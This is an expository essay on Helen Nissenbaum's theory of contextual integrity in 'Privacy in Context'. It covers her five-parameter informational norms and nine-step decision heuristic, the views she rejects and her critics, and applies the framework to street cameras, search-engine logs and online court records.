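# Helen Nissenbaum's "Privacy in Context": the framework of contextual integrity and how to apply it

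## What the book argues and which views of privacy it rejects

In *Privacy in Context*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2009) argues that the right to privacy is a right to the appropriate flow of personal information. People regularly give doctors, banks, employers and friends facts about themselves, usually without minding. They resent it when information goes to the wrong party, or on terms that nobody in that setting would have expected. Nissenbaum uses "contextual integrity" to name both her theory and the condition in which personal information flows according to the legitimate norms of its social context. A woman can therefore keep her privacy while many people know a good deal about her, provided that each of them learned it appropriately.

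Stanford University Press published the book in November 2009 under its Stanford Law Books imprint, with a copyright date of 2010, so citations give either year. It is 304 pages long and subtitled *Technology, Policy, and the Integrity of Social Life*. Nissenbaum was then a professor of media and of computer science at New York University. In the first of the book's three parts, she describes how information technology has made it possible to watch people, build huge databases about them, and spread the results anywhere. Her examples include closed-circuit cameras, electronic toll systems that log passing cars, and web cookies, according to Wong's *Review Essay Helen Nissenbaum's Privacy in Context*. In the second part, she critically surveys earlier theories of privacy. The framework begins on page 127, and Nissenbaum applies it to cases in the ninth chapter, *Privacy Rights in Context*.

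### Privacy in public

The book grew out of a puzzle that Nissenbaum had worked on since the late 1990s and called "privacy in public". People object when someone collects, combines and passes on facts about them that were already visible in the street or on record, even though under most theories of privacy they have no grounds to object.

Nissenbaum's leading example in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), the paper that developed the problem, is Lotus Marketplace: Households, a CD-ROM announced in April 1990 by the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax. It would have held the names, addresses, marital status, household income and likely purchases of about 120 million people in the United States, with some of the information recorded and some inferred. The companies received an estimated 30,000 letters of protest and cancelled the product in January 1991, before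 its release. The executives admitted no wrong, saying they had planned to use only information from the public domain and that none of it was sensitive. Nissenbaum thinks the protesters won very little, because nobody had established exactly what was wrong with the product, and within a few years ordinary commercial practice had gone far beyond it.

Nissenbaum argues that philosophers and lawyers had neglected the issue partly because they tied privacy to a private sphere, which made "privacy in public" sound like a contradiction. They also had what she calls the "knock-down" argument. If you walk through town in a red sweater, you cannot expect passers-by to avert their eyes, forget what they saw or keep quiet about it, since that would restrict their freedom far too much. Even the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, who thought privacy essential to forming a self, conceded that it includes no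 right "never to be seen even on a crowded street". American courts reasoned similarly. In *California v. Greenwood* the Supreme Court allowed police to search rubbish that a man had put out for collection, and in another case a federal appeals court allowed tax agents to piece together documents that the suspect had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide.

Until recently, the problem hardly existed. Nissenbaum imagines a man whom one stranger sees buying three cases of wine, another overhears discussing his son with a teacher, and a third notices at a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each observer learns only a little about him. Court and property records were open to all, but anyone who wanted them had to travel to the courthouse and copy them by hand. Theorists did not notice how much these inefficiencies protected people until computers removed them.

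Nissenbaum does not treat indignation as proof, since thirty thousand angry letters might reflect only a preference or a confusion. But she finds two features in the practices themselves that would justify the anger. The first is that information leaves the setting in which people gave it. For example, a supermarket sells its purchase records to a list service for magazine subscriptions. In another case, a murderer found the actress Rebecca Schaeffer through her driver's records, and the public was indignant about the records as well as the murder. The second feature is aggregation, which can turn facts that reveal little on their own into a detailed portrait of a person, including things she never told anyone. Nissenbaum borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Larry Hunter. Looking out of your window is harmless, but if all the neighbours wrote down everything they saw from theirs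 and pooled their notes, they would have a dossier on everyone in the street.

In this paper, Nissenbaum used the term "contextual integrity" for what such practices break. She admitted that she had no ready theory of contexts, and she saw a danger in relying only on norms. If the norms are only current conventions, people will get used to surveillance, new conventions will form around it, and the objection will no longer apply. At least some of the norms must therefore protect something valuable in its own right. She found support in the philosopher James Rachels, who had argued that people make their relationships close or distant partly by choosing who knows what about them.

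Six years later, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed the idea as a benchmark for privacy in general in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, published in the *Washington Law Review*. In this version each context has two types of norm, which Zimmer (2005) explains with a medical example in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness determine what information belongs in a context, so a patient's physical condition belongs in a medical context but her salary does not. Norms of distribution govern where the information may then go. By the time she wrote *Privacy in Context*, a short essay with the same title as the book, Nissenbaum (2007) had merged the two types, because attempts to formalise the theory had shown that the kind of information and the terms of its transmission were two variables in a single norm. The essay also contains what she calls "the barest sketch" of how to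 judge a new practice by the purposes of its setting. The book added a full account of contexts, norms with five parameters, and a nine-step procedure for determining whether a practice departs from the norms and, if so, whether the departure is justified.

### Control, access and the public/private divide

The most influential view she rejects defines privacy as control. The American scholar Alan Westin made it famous, and the legal philosopher Charles Fried described privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves" (quoted in Shmatikov, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*).

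Nissenbaum replies that control by the subject is only one of many conditions under which information may properly pass. A witness under oath, for example, has to answer, and the governing condition there is closer to compulsion. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum 2019), her later restatement of the theory, adds the converse case, in which the user has control of a sort but it protects almost nothing. Under the "notice and choice" model that most websites follow, a company announces what it will do, the user accepts or leaves, and the company then counts as having respected her privacy no matter what it does with the data. Nissenbaum also worries that defining privacy as control weakens the right. In a 2010 interview that Wong quotes, she observed that a right to control would of course have to be "moderated, traded-off, compromised for the general good". No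 society could give each person a veto over everything that others know about her, and a right that has to give way so often has little force.

The control view still has supporters despite these arguments. Birnhack (2023), in *In Defense of Privacy-As-Control (Properly Understood)*, describes it as a dominant framework on both sides of the Atlantic, even though mentioning it makes the audience at the American privacy law conference roll their eyes. The two camps are somewhat closer than they look. Nissenbaum accepts consent as the right condition for a great many information flows, but she denies that privacy consists in consent.

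Other theorists define privacy by access. For the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, it is a limit on others' access to a person, whether through information, attention or physical closeness. Reiman, as Wong reports him, defines it as the condition in which other people lack access to some information about you or some experience of you. Such definitions make it clear when privacy has increased or decreased. Nissenbaum objects to equating privacy with information not being shared, because every useful exchange of information would then reduce it. Tax authorities learn what people earn, landlords look into tenants' finances, and clients ask about their lawyers' qualifications. If each of these is a loss of privacy, then privacy always conflicts with everything else people value, and it will usually be outweighed. In her view, these cases involve no trade-off, because the flows of information are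 appropriate and so nobody has given up any privacy.

A defender of Gavison could plausibly answer that a loss of privacy need not be a wrong, and that a patient who undresses for an examination has plainly lost some. But the definition then leaves open which losses matter, which is what people were asking about Lotus Marketplace. Nissenbaum makes this complaint about philosophical theories of privacy more generally. New systems usually threaten privacy and bring some benefit at the same time. If we can use a theory only to identify the threat, the outcome is left to a struggle between interest groups.

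Nissenbaum also rejects the practice of dividing the world into public and private and attaching privacy only to the private half. She points out that writers draw the line in different places. Sometimes it separates citizens from the state, sometimes family life from civic life, and sometimes intimate information from the rest. It can even move within a house, where a living room is private in relation to the street but public in relation to the bedrooms. More seriously, the division gives wrong answers in both directions. Patients tell their doctors very intimate things without feeling violated, while customers of the electronics chain Radio Shack were annoyed when a clerk wanted a name and address for a cash purchase. Whether it is appropriate to ask for a piece of information also depends on the setting. A question about marital status is out of place in an interview for a job as a bank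 manager but ordinary on a date. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, whom she quotes, describes a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality from her family and colleagues in Sacramento. Classifying that fact as either public or private would misdescribe her situation.

In the interview, Nissenbaum called the distinction "a terrible dead-end" for thinking about a right to privacy, though she accepted that it is useful elsewhere in political and legal philosophy. Wong notes that the book's critique is not "a total rejection". Nissenbaum would let the designers of a hospital's records system mark mental disorders as more sensitive than most other conditions, but she objects to letting one such label decide every case.

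The divide affects practice mainly through the claim that information shared with anyone is thereafter "up for grabs". Nissenbaum first answered this claim in 1998 with the example of a supermarket. Shoppers accept that other shoppers will see into their carts, but they do not thereby agree that someone may record the contents, sell the records, and use them to model and manipulate their behaviour. She distinguished exposing something to view from giving up control over it, and pointed to copyright, which lets an author publish a book without giving up control of it. This argument still relied on the idea of control, whereas the book emphasises who receives the information. One extract from the book, put online by Internet2, a networking consortium of American universities, discusses companies that compile and sell personal records of every kind. Their defenders hold that such firms are at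 worst no more troubling than the neighbourhood gossip. She replies that this argument overlooks how much it matters to specify the actual and potential recipients. The 2019 restatement makes the point more concretely by distinguishing ten people glancing into your cart on ten occasions from one party recording what is in it and keeping the record.

This shows that the two flows differ, contrary to the "up for grabs" argument, but not yet that the data broker's flow is wrong.

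### Contexts and informational norms

For Nissenbaum, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its context. The book defines a context as a structured social setting with characteristic roles, activities, norms and purposes. In health care, her usual example, the roles include patient, physician, nurse, receptionist and bookkeeper, and the activities include examinations, blood tests and treatments. Norms set out what people in each role may and must do. For example, a physician owes a patient confidentiality, and a patient is expected to describe her symptoms. The purposes are to relieve illness and promote health.

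A context's purposes make its other elements understandable. Nissenbaum imagines a visitor from outer space who reports home on a hospital and describes only who does what to whom. His audience would not understand why people were cutting each other open unless they knew what a hospital is for. In 2019 she wrote that she had not stressed this enough in earlier work, including the book, and that purposes and values "define the very essence" of a context. People also disagree about these purposes and values. Most of us agree that medicine should cure disease, but we may disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure, or whether a doctor should steer a patient who is choosing badly. Nissenbaum also warns against thinking of contexts as places. Health care typically happens in a hospital, but the building does not define the context.

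The idea that society is made up of separate domains is an old one, and in her 2004 article Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's version of it. In *Spheres of Justice*, Walzer argued that different social goods should be distributed on different principles, such as medical care by need and prizes by merit. Injustice arises when success in one sphere buys advantage in another, as when wealth buys political office, and Walzer called this tyranny. Nissenbaum applied this idea to information, arguing that public surveillance "constitutes injustice and even tyranny" because it breaks the norms of the contexts the information came from. She took from Walzer the idea of many spheres, each with its own rules, and a reason to treat breaches of those rules as a matter of justice, but she did not adopt his whole theory. By 2019 she was listing him with the sociologist Pierre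 Bourdieu and the philosopher John Searle as people who divide up social life in roughly this way, and she declined to commit herself to any of their accounts.

Informational norms are the norms of a context that concern the passage of personal information from one party to another. The book's definition, in the extracts at Internet2, covers who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and the condition under which it passes. "Norm" is close in meaning to "rule", but Nissenbaum prefers the looser word because rules tend to be explicit and to come from an authority, and norms need not. For example, a statute requires people to report their earnings to the tax office, but most people know not to ask a colleague what she earns even though no statute forbids it.

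## How to describe an information flow and find the norm it breaks

The book calls its nine-step procedure a decision heuristic. In the first six steps, an evaluator compares a new practice with entrenched norms, the ones that people already follow. The extracts at Internet2 give these steps roughly as follows:

1. Describe the practice as a set of information flows.
2. Identify the prevailing context at a familiar level of generality, such as health care, and note any narrower context inside it, such as a teaching hospital, that the practice might affect.
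3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the entrenched norms that apply, and the significant points at which the practice departs from them.
6. Make a prima facie assessment.

If the practice changes the actors, the type of information or the transmission principle, the evaluator records a prima facie violation of contextual integrity. Much as in law, "prima facie" means that the finding stands unless somebody rebuts it. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the entrenched norm, but a defender of the new practice can overcome the presumption by showing that the practice is morally better. Her examples of prima facie violations include a priest telling a third party what he heard in confession and, hypothetically, the US Census Bureau sharing its raw data with the immigration service.

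### The five parameters

A complete informational norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. Nissenbaum illustrates this with a rule from HIPAA, the American law on health records. As she describes it, a health provider may disclose a patient's psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved. The provider is the sender, the patient is both subject and recipient, the notes are the type of information, and the psychiatrist's approval is the transmission principle. An analyst who asked only whether the notes are sensitive, or only whether the patient agrees, would get this rule wrong.

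The description identifies actors by their roles. Calling a recipient a "doctor" rather than "person A" matters because a doctor has particular training and duties. In a November 2025 lecture, Nissenbaum started with the rule that schools must tell parents about their children's progress. She then replaced the school with a university, and the parents with companies, and asked each time whether the student would have to give permission. Types of information also depend on the setting: diagnoses in medicine, grades in education, donations in a church. Nissenbaum notes in the book that people easily handle such categories when they fill in forms.

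Readers have found the transmission principle the most puzzling of the five parameters, though most examples are familiar. Confidentiality bars the recipient from passing the information on. Reciprocity requires information to flow in both directions. A recipient may also be entitled to the information, deserve it or need it. The law may compel the subject to reveal it, or one party may sell it to another. Notice requires that the subject knows about the flow, and consent requires that she permits it. These conditions can be combined and refined almost without end. For example, a parent can consent on behalf of a child, and a search warrant is a judge's authorisation, given only on a showing of probable cause. In the 2025 lecture, Nissenbaum complained that the notice-and-choice model reduces privacy to this one parameter and allows it only one value.

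She insists on all five because a description that leaves one out is ambiguous, and people will fill the gap differently. For example, when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on Facebook users, people were angry about the missing consent and about who the recipient was. She allows shortcuts in a closed setting. The designer of a hospital's access system, for instance, can usually assume the subject is a patient.

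The five parameters may not be enough. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged her to add one for how the recipient uses the information, since American health and financial privacy rules often refer to use. By 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". A company that is barred from receiving certain data from another company can often buy that company instead, and a rule about use would still bind the buyer afterwards.

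### A passer-by and a camera

Defenders of street cameras argue that the cameras don't violate privacy because any passer-by could see the same people, which is a version of the "knock-down" argument. Nissenbaum replies that at least the transmission principle has changed. A pedestrian can see the passers-by who see her but not whoever is watching through the camera, so the flow is no longer reciprocal.

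Suppose a shopkeeper stands in his doorway and watches a neighbour walk past with a suitcase. She can see him watching, and can wave or cross the road. Now suppose he watches the same stretch of pavement from the back room, on a live monitor that records nothing. He learns the same facts about her, but she can no longer see him watching or respond. Under step 6, this loss of reciprocity alone is enough for a prima facie violation. A test based only on whether she was in public would give the same result in both cases.

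Most real cameras change more than this. The recipient may be a police force or a company, which may pass the pictures on. Nissenbaum similarly distinguishes a Google Street View car that photographs a house from a passer-by who looks at it or even takes a picture. Prégent (2025) criticizes contextual integrity (CI) in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, but she grants that it explains why a street camera differs from an old lady watching from her window. Reciprocity cannot be the whole explanation, since the old lady may be sitting behind a net curtain. Part of the difference must be who is watching, and part must be that the camera's owner can keep a record. Recording fits the scheme less neatly, because none of the five parameters covers how long a recipient keeps information. An evaluator would have to add that as a condition on the transmission.

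### How to discover a norm

Step 5 assumes the evaluator can find the norms. Some are in statutes and professional codes. For the unwritten ones, Nissenbaum and the business scholar Kirsten Martin use a factorial vignette survey, in which people rate short descriptions of information flows. One of Nissenbaum's sample questions is whether a professor may tell the department chair, without the student's consent, that the student has a poor attendance record. In her studies with Martin, respondents answered on a scale from −100 to +100. If the researcher changes only the recipient, say from the chair to a future employer, any consistent change in the ratings must be due to the recipient. A full survey varies several elements across many vignettes, and the researchers use statistics to separate the effect of each element.

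Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, used the method to challenge two older ways of measuring people's views on privacy. One asks people to rate how sensitive various kinds of information are. The other is Alan Westin's division of the public into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". Westin's division had lent support to regulation by notice and choice, because letting each person choose seems sensible if people differ that much in how far they care about privacy. Martin and Nissenbaum repeated the main parts of both measures. They also asked 569 respondents to rate how well a series of vignettes met their privacy expectations, and systematically varied who received the data and what the recipient used it for.

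The ratings for sensitive information depended heavily on the recipient and the use, and relatively little on Westin's categories. On average, even the "unconcerned" rated the vignettes as failing to meet their expectations, and respondents in all three categories largely agreed on what counts as a violation. Martin and Nissenbaum use this to explain the "privacy paradox", in which people say in surveys that they care deeply about privacy and then sign up for loyalty cards and apps. In their view, a survey question that omits the recipient or the use is too vague to predict what people will do in a particular situation.

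This is good evidence against treating sensitivity as a fixed property of information. It is weaker evidence for the theory's list of parameters, because one of the two elements the study varied was use, which is not on the list. Martin also worked on a larger survey, about mobile devices, in which 1,915 people rated 77,480 vignettes, or about 40 each, between May 2013 and February 2014. She and her co-author designed it to examine how expectations vary with the social context of what people do on their phones and with factors such as who collects the data.

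These surveys measure expectations, and a widely shared expectation may still be a bad one. Martin and Nissenbaum accepted this in a later article, calling popular opinion "but one determinant of legitimate privacy expectations".

### Search engines and the library

In one case, the book examines companies that log what people type into search engines. The person searching is both subject and sender. The recipients are the company and anyone it shares the log with. The type of information is the query, and the transmission principle is whatever the company's terms allow. Steps 2 and 5 are difficult here because search engines had no settled norms of their own.

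Nissenbaum's answer is to look for an older activity with the same purpose. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) compares using a search engine to doing research or looking through a library catalogue. Librarians have long treated what their patrons read as confidential, a norm set out in the American Library Association's Library Bill of Rights. Nissenbaum concludes that search histories should be strictly confidential too, and that companies should perhaps delete them promptly, as many public libraries do with their records. By this standard, a company that passes identifiable search histories to others commits a prima facie violation.

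Nissenbaum's critics disagree about how closely she meant to compare web searches to library records. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), quotes page 195 of her book as calling library records a "plausible if not complete comparison point". Prégent quotes only "complete comparison point" and presents it as Nissenbaum's assertion. The full phrase most naturally means that the comparison is plausible but incomplete, so the shortened quotation makes her claim much stronger. Correcting the quotation does not answer Prégent's objection, however, because an evaluator who borrows a norm based on a partial similarity is still borrowing it.

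Prégent objects that borrowing norms from another context undermines the theory's own reasoning. According to Nissenbaum, entrenched norms deserve respect because they developed over time within a particular context to serve its purposes. Outside that context, they lose the basis for that respect. Prégent would let an evaluator use a library's norms for paper records to judge the same library's digital records, but not to judge Google.

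This argument assumes that web search belongs to a context of its own. Prégent has some grounds for this, since she quotes the book as placing the practice "in the context of the Web". But in 2011 Nissenbaum denied that the internet is a context. She regards it as a medium through which people bank, worship, shop and study, and she expects the norms of those activities to apply online too. If looking something up is the same social activity in a library and on Google, the norm is still in its original context. But people also use search engines to buy shoes and find plumbers, and the norms of a library don't obviously apply to those searches.

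Prégent also argues that an evaluator could pick a more convenient comparison. Newspapers, television news and the Yellow Pages are public repositories of information too, and their norm is open access. Logging queries would not seem to break that norm, so the evaluator would never reach the later steps. Her examples are poorly chosen, because open access applies to what a newspaper publishes, whereas a query log contains information about the person searching. A publisher collects no such information when someone buys a newspaper at a kiosk. Magazine publishers would have been a better example, since they have long sold their subscriber lists. An evaluator who started from that practice would be much more lenient towards search companies than one who started from the library.

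Her second objection applies even if the library is the right comparison. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA Patriot Act also regulated access to library records and allowed librarians to pass them to the government. An evaluator who put security first might have taken the Act as the prevailing norm and approved of state access to search histories. Prégent draws here on the sociologist James Rule, who doubts that reasonable observers would agree on which norm should prevail.

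In 2001, Nissenbaum could reasonably answer that the librarians' norm was decades old and the Act was new, so under step 5 confidentiality was the benchmark and the Act departed from it. This answer gets weaker with time, because a statute that stays in force for years can become entrenched too. An evaluator who then has to decide which of two established norms should prevail is making a moral judgement at step 5, although the heuristic leaves those judgements to later steps.

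Diamantis accepts the library comparison for the sake of argument. When he took his son to get a library card, he had to hand over his driver's licence, and he notes that giving a false one would have been a felony. If Google is like a library, it could apparently demand proof of identity before every search, and anyone who searched without giving it might be violating Google's privacy. More broadly, he worries about how corporate lawyers could use such analogies in court.

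The reply is that libraries ask for identification when they lend books because they want the books back. Zimmer writes in *The “Privacy” Special Issue of the Journal of Intellectual Freedom & Privacy* that most librarians do only limited tracking of users, keep data for a short time and generally let people browse anonymously. Searching the web is closer to browsing than to borrowing. But *Privacy in Context* compares web searches with borrowing records as well as catalogues, which gives Diamantis grounds for his objection. His example shows that an evaluator who applies one library norm has to explain why the others do not apply too.

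### When there is no norm to find

Nissenbaum had conceded part of this in 2019, before either critic wrote. She said audiences had brought her countless practices with no reasonable precursor. Step counters, for example, can record features of a person's gait and reveal early muscle and joint problems, and the data passes through several new layers of companies. She accepted that finding the relevant entrenched norms "may even be impossible" and that the heuristic's mechanics needed to be relaxed and revised.

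Her solution is to drop the comparison where necessary. The evaluator still describes the flow with all five parameters, but then directly considers the interests, values and purposes at stake. In 2011 she had given the example of a politician's website where citizens can comment. No existing rule covers the digital traces that visitors leave, but the site's purpose is frank political discussion, and people who expect monitoring are less frank.

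She adds that contextual integrity does no worse here than any other account of privacy in which social norms play a role. That is a modest defence, because someone who defines privacy as consent can still ask whether the user agreed. She also does not discuss the problem this creates for critics of a new practice. The presumption in step 6 favours entrenched norms, so without such norms there is no presumption against the practice, and critics have to argue their whole case on its merits.

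### Data without meaning

The framework handles inferred information fairly well. The retailer Target analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still be shocked that it knows about a pregnancy. Nissenbaum holds that pregnancy is a separate type of information with its own norms, which still apply when a company infers the fact instead of asking for it. Those norms may even justify tighter limits on the purchase data.

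Flows of what Nissenbaum calls "data primitives", raw traces such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click, a sensor reading or a pair of GPS coordinates, are harder to describe. She compares these traces to an impression in wet sand, which one person sees as a mark, another as a man's footprint, and a skilled tracker as the print of an escaped prisoner. A click may turn out to be an order for shoes or a search for information about syphilis. Until somebody interprets the click, it has no information type that people would recognise, so the evaluator has to leave one of the five parameters blank and no norm applies.

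When a device is being designed, often nobody can say what its data will eventually reveal. A manufacturer of systems that control light and temperature in large buildings told Nissenbaum that privacy could not be designed into them, since the sensors recorded only temperature, light and motion. But anyone with the readings and a list of office numbers could work out who was where. Researchers have also applied machine learning to smartphone readings to predict whether the owner has an impulsivity disorder.

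Location data is an example of how this misleads users. Nissenbaum cites the 2016 survey's finding that people judge location flows more discerningly when the description names a meaningful place, such as a hospital, than when it gives coordinates, even though coordinates are more precise. If a user refuses to share her coordinates, an app can comply and still infer by other means that she is in a hospital.

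Rival theories eventually face the same difficulty. Someone who defines privacy as secrecy needs to know what the data means before she can say which losses matter, and a user cannot meaningfully consent to releasing data if she does not understand its significance.

Nissenbaum considers it untenable to wait for each harmful inference to come to light. She would require companies to open their methods of inference to inspection and to prove that the results do no harm. She and three colleagues were also developing the idea of "origin" to supplement the theory when the type of information is no longer a reliable basis for limiting its flow.

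## How to judge whether a new flow is justified

An evaluator who judges new practices by existing norms will object to every real change. Nissenbaum acknowledges this problem in the book, where she calls the framework, as described up to that point, "inherently conservative" (extracts at Internet2). In 2019 she gave two reasons for not leaving it that way: many new flows of information do a great deal of good, and if established norms always prevailed under the theory, people could use it to describe those norms but not to criticise bad ones.

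Her solution is the presumption at step 6, which a morally better practice can overcome. Nissenbaum gives the established norm this head start because she takes it to be a settled compromise between people with different interests. That is also why she speaks of "appropriate" flows and not of correct or excellent ones. The evaluator uses the last three steps to decide whether the new practice has earned its place:

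7. Consider the general moral and political effects, including harms, threats to freedom and autonomy, and consequences for power, justice, equality and democracy.
8. Consider how the practice affects the values, goals and ends of the context, and what the findings of step 7 mean in the light of them.
9. Recommend for or against the practice.

### Why reporting a disease is not a trade-off

Step 7 covers the considerations usually raised in privacy debates. In 2019 Nissenbaum divided these into the interests of the people affected and wider ethical and political values. People have an interest in avoiding identity theft and embarrassment, and in being able to keep some relationships closer than others. Fairness is one of the wider values, since an official who learns something about you may use it against you unjustly.

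Nissenbaum argues that information is a more effective tool in the hands of the strong, and that the firms selling personal data cater mainly to wealthy businesses and government bodies. A flow that is open to all on equal terms can therefore still do badly at step 7, where she considers power. This is her reply to writers who would stop resisting surveillance and instead create a "transparent society", in which everybody can watch everybody else.

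Step 8 sets Nissenbaum's theory apart. In 2019, when she conceded that she had underemphasised purposes, she added that people often overlook this part of her theory. Voting shows why it matters. Secrecy protects elections because officials who knew how citizens voted could punish them for it. But constituents need to see how their legislators vote in order to hold them to account. An evaluator who asked only whether openness is good would miss this difference.

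Nissenbaum's fullest example is medical records. Employers would like to hire the healthiest candidates, marketers would like to find customers for a new drug, and users of a dating site might want healthy partners. If the evaluator only weighs these interests against the patient's, the result depends on how much each party stands to gain. Nissenbaum thinks most debates stop at this weighing. At step 8 the evaluator also considers that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or stay away altogether, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. Confidentiality therefore serves health care even when a patient doesn't mind who sees their records.

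But doctors also have to report certain infectious diseases to public health officials, which departs from strict confidentiality. Nissenbaum considers the reporting acceptable "because it supports values of the healthcare context". Preventing illness is part of the purpose of health care, and officials who pool such reports can trace illnesses to a toxic chemical or a dirty restaurant and contain the spread of disease. Most people would instead defend the reporting by saying that the patient's privacy must give way to other people's safety. Nissenbaum rejects this defence because an appropriate flow doesn't reduce the patient's privacy, even though it makes the information less secret.

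The distinction matters in practice. If privacy gave way to any large enough benefit, an employer with a lot of money at stake could ask for the same reports. Under step 8, the employer would have to show that receiving them makes people healthier. The same reasoning limits the health officials, because patients might stop seeing doctors if they expected officials to pass the reports to the police.

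Still, a patient with a stigmatised disease may be harmed for other people's benefit. Even if we call the flow appropriate, a conflict remains within health care between the individual patient and the health of the population, and Nissenbaum acknowledges that people disagree about which matters more. The heuristic also has no rule for weighing step 7 against step 8 when they support different conclusions.

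### All nine steps: court records on the web

In June 2005 the Maryland Court of Appeals ordered courts to provide electronic access to information that people previously had to read on paper at the courthouse. Prosecutors and victims' advocates protested, according to *Electronic Access to Court Records* (2007). Supporters of online access usually argue that "public is public". Courthouse News quotes guidelines for courts under which access "should not change depending upon whether access is remote or at the courthouse". Nissenbaum suggests comparing the five parameters before and after the change. Suppose a court file comes from an assault case in which a woman testified against her former partner.

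In the new practice (step 1), the court puts the file on a website where anyone can search for it by name. The context (step 2) is the administration of justice, with the criminal courts as a narrower context inside it. The subjects (step 3) are the defendant, the victim and the witnesses, and the court is the sender. The recipients used to be people who came to the courthouse, and now they include employers, data brokers and the defendant's friends in another state. The type of information has not changed, but it was always sensitive. Ardia notes in *Privacy and Court Records* that files contain everything from social security numbers to the names of sexual assault victims.

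The transmission principle (step 4) has changed a great deal. People used to have to travel to the courthouse and ask a clerk for a particular file. Patricia Jessamy, then the chief prosecutor in Baltimore, saw "a marked difference" between dealing with someone face to face and looking up a record online. An online reader can stay anonymous and copy thousands of files in an afternoon.

Step 5 is the hard one. The formal norm is that court files are open to everyone, and the website complies with it. In practice, people were protected because the files were so hard to search that few strangers ever read them. Lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity". Nobody designed it, so a supporter of online access could reasonably say that it was a side effect of paper records and never a norm.

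Martin and Nissenbaum's *Privacy of Public Data*, published in 2017 as *Privacy Interests in Public Records*, provides some evidence against that view. They again used vignettes, this time about facts that government records commonly contain, such as marital status, property ownership and criminal history. They varied who received the information and where the recipient got it. Respondents objected whenever the source was a data broker, even though the same facts were available in public records. So people do seem to have norms about public records that are narrower than "open to everyone". But the study covers public records in general, and respondents may have given little thought to why courts open their files.

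If the evaluator counts the old conditions of access as part of the norm, the website is a prima facie violation (step 6). If she considers only the written rule, only the medium has changed, and she never reaches the moral questions. The first reading is better because it opens the inquiry without settling it, so the website's defenders can still show that the new flow is justified.

At step 7, there is much to weigh on both sides. The Maryland protesters feared that easier access would help people intimidate witnesses and victims. *Brokering Safety* describes a woman whose stalker kept finding her even after she changed her name, city and career. She dreaded seeing her name on people-search sites, and data brokers draw on public records, including court files. On the other side, IAPP's *Assessing public information in the digital age* (2012) points out that legal scholars and investigative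 journalists rely on court records. Online access also helps anyone who lives far from a courthouse.

At step 8, the evaluator asks what open courts are for. Bailey and Burkell argue in the *Ottawa Law Review* that open courts serve transparency and access to justice, and that online access to personal details about parties and witnesses contributes little to either. Their argument is mostly convincing, but a reporter checking whether a judge favours certain landlords needs the landlords' names. Openness can also damage the courts' work. Morrison (2009) writes in *Privacy, Accountability, and the Cooperating Defendant* that instant access to criminal files is in "fundamental tension" with many goals of criminal justice. A witness who expects strangers to read her address may decide not to testify.

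The recommendation (step 9) can be to allow a flow with changes, since, as Nissenbaum points out, a regulator can adjust each of the five parameters separately. For example, an evaluator could recommend putting judgments online without addresses or victims' names and keeping the full files at the courthouse. Bailey and Burkell similarly want to put some "friction" back into access to personal information. However, Ardia warns against courts excluding whole categories of information instead of balancing interests case by case.

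*Electronic Court Record Access* (2014) raises a more basic objection, that judging access by context threatens the neutrality that has been central to American freedom-of-information policy since the civil rights era. A clerk who is allowed to ask why someone wants a file can turn away people he dislikes. Removing addresses avoids this problem because the rule is the same for every reader. Admitting only approved kinds of recipient is still open to the objection, although the recipient is one of the parameters Nissenbaum would let regulators adjust.

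### Who decides what a context is for

The court example was fairly straightforward because most people agree on what courts are for. Rule (2019), in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, doubts that such agreement is common. He argues that norms are volatile and contested, especially in privacy, and that thinkers favour whichever interpretation fits the values they already hold. He thinks this flexibility helps explain why the theory appeals to policymakers, who can use it to defuse conflicts without settling them.

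Prégent applies the point to health care, Nissenbaum's favourite context. Much of American health care is a market, and an observer could just as well conclude that its dominant values are efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to market quickly, not the relief of illness. Prégent adds that it is unclear whether the heuristic relies on the values a context has or the ones it ought to have. Under the values it has, a company might justify selling prescription data because the sales make the market more efficient. An evaluator who instead uses the values it ought to have needs a moral argument for them, and the context no longer supplies an independent standard.

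Nissenbaum agrees that purposes are often the most disputed part of a context, but she offers no method for settling the disputes. Rule concludes that evaluations will be "friendly persuasion" and not unique right answers. Few ethical theories would meet the demanding standard of producing unique right answers, and some disputes about purposes don't affect the result. For example, people who disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure can both reject an employer's request for medical files. Rule's objection still holds where the disagreement does affect the result.

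### Slow change and old injustice

The legal scholar Lisa Austin objected in 2003 that once a society is used to public surveillance, a theory based on its norms cannot explain what is wrong with that surveillance. She was writing before Nissenbaum published the 2004 article and, later, steps 7 to 9, though Nissenbaum had recognized the danger in 1998. Those steps only partly help. Suppose a city installs cameras without recording the footage, starts recording five years later, and adds face recognition five years after that. An evaluator can flag each change when it happens, but if nobody does, the cameras become entrenched and the presumption in favor of entrenched practices protects them.

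A related problem is that unjust norms may last because they suit powerful people. Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that critical theorists might call her picture of norms as settled compromises naive. She hoped that a clear-eyed evaluation would be "as likely as any" to expose what she called the tyranny of convention. But the heuristic begins by describing a new practice, so an old injustice may never be evaluated unless someone chooses to examine it.

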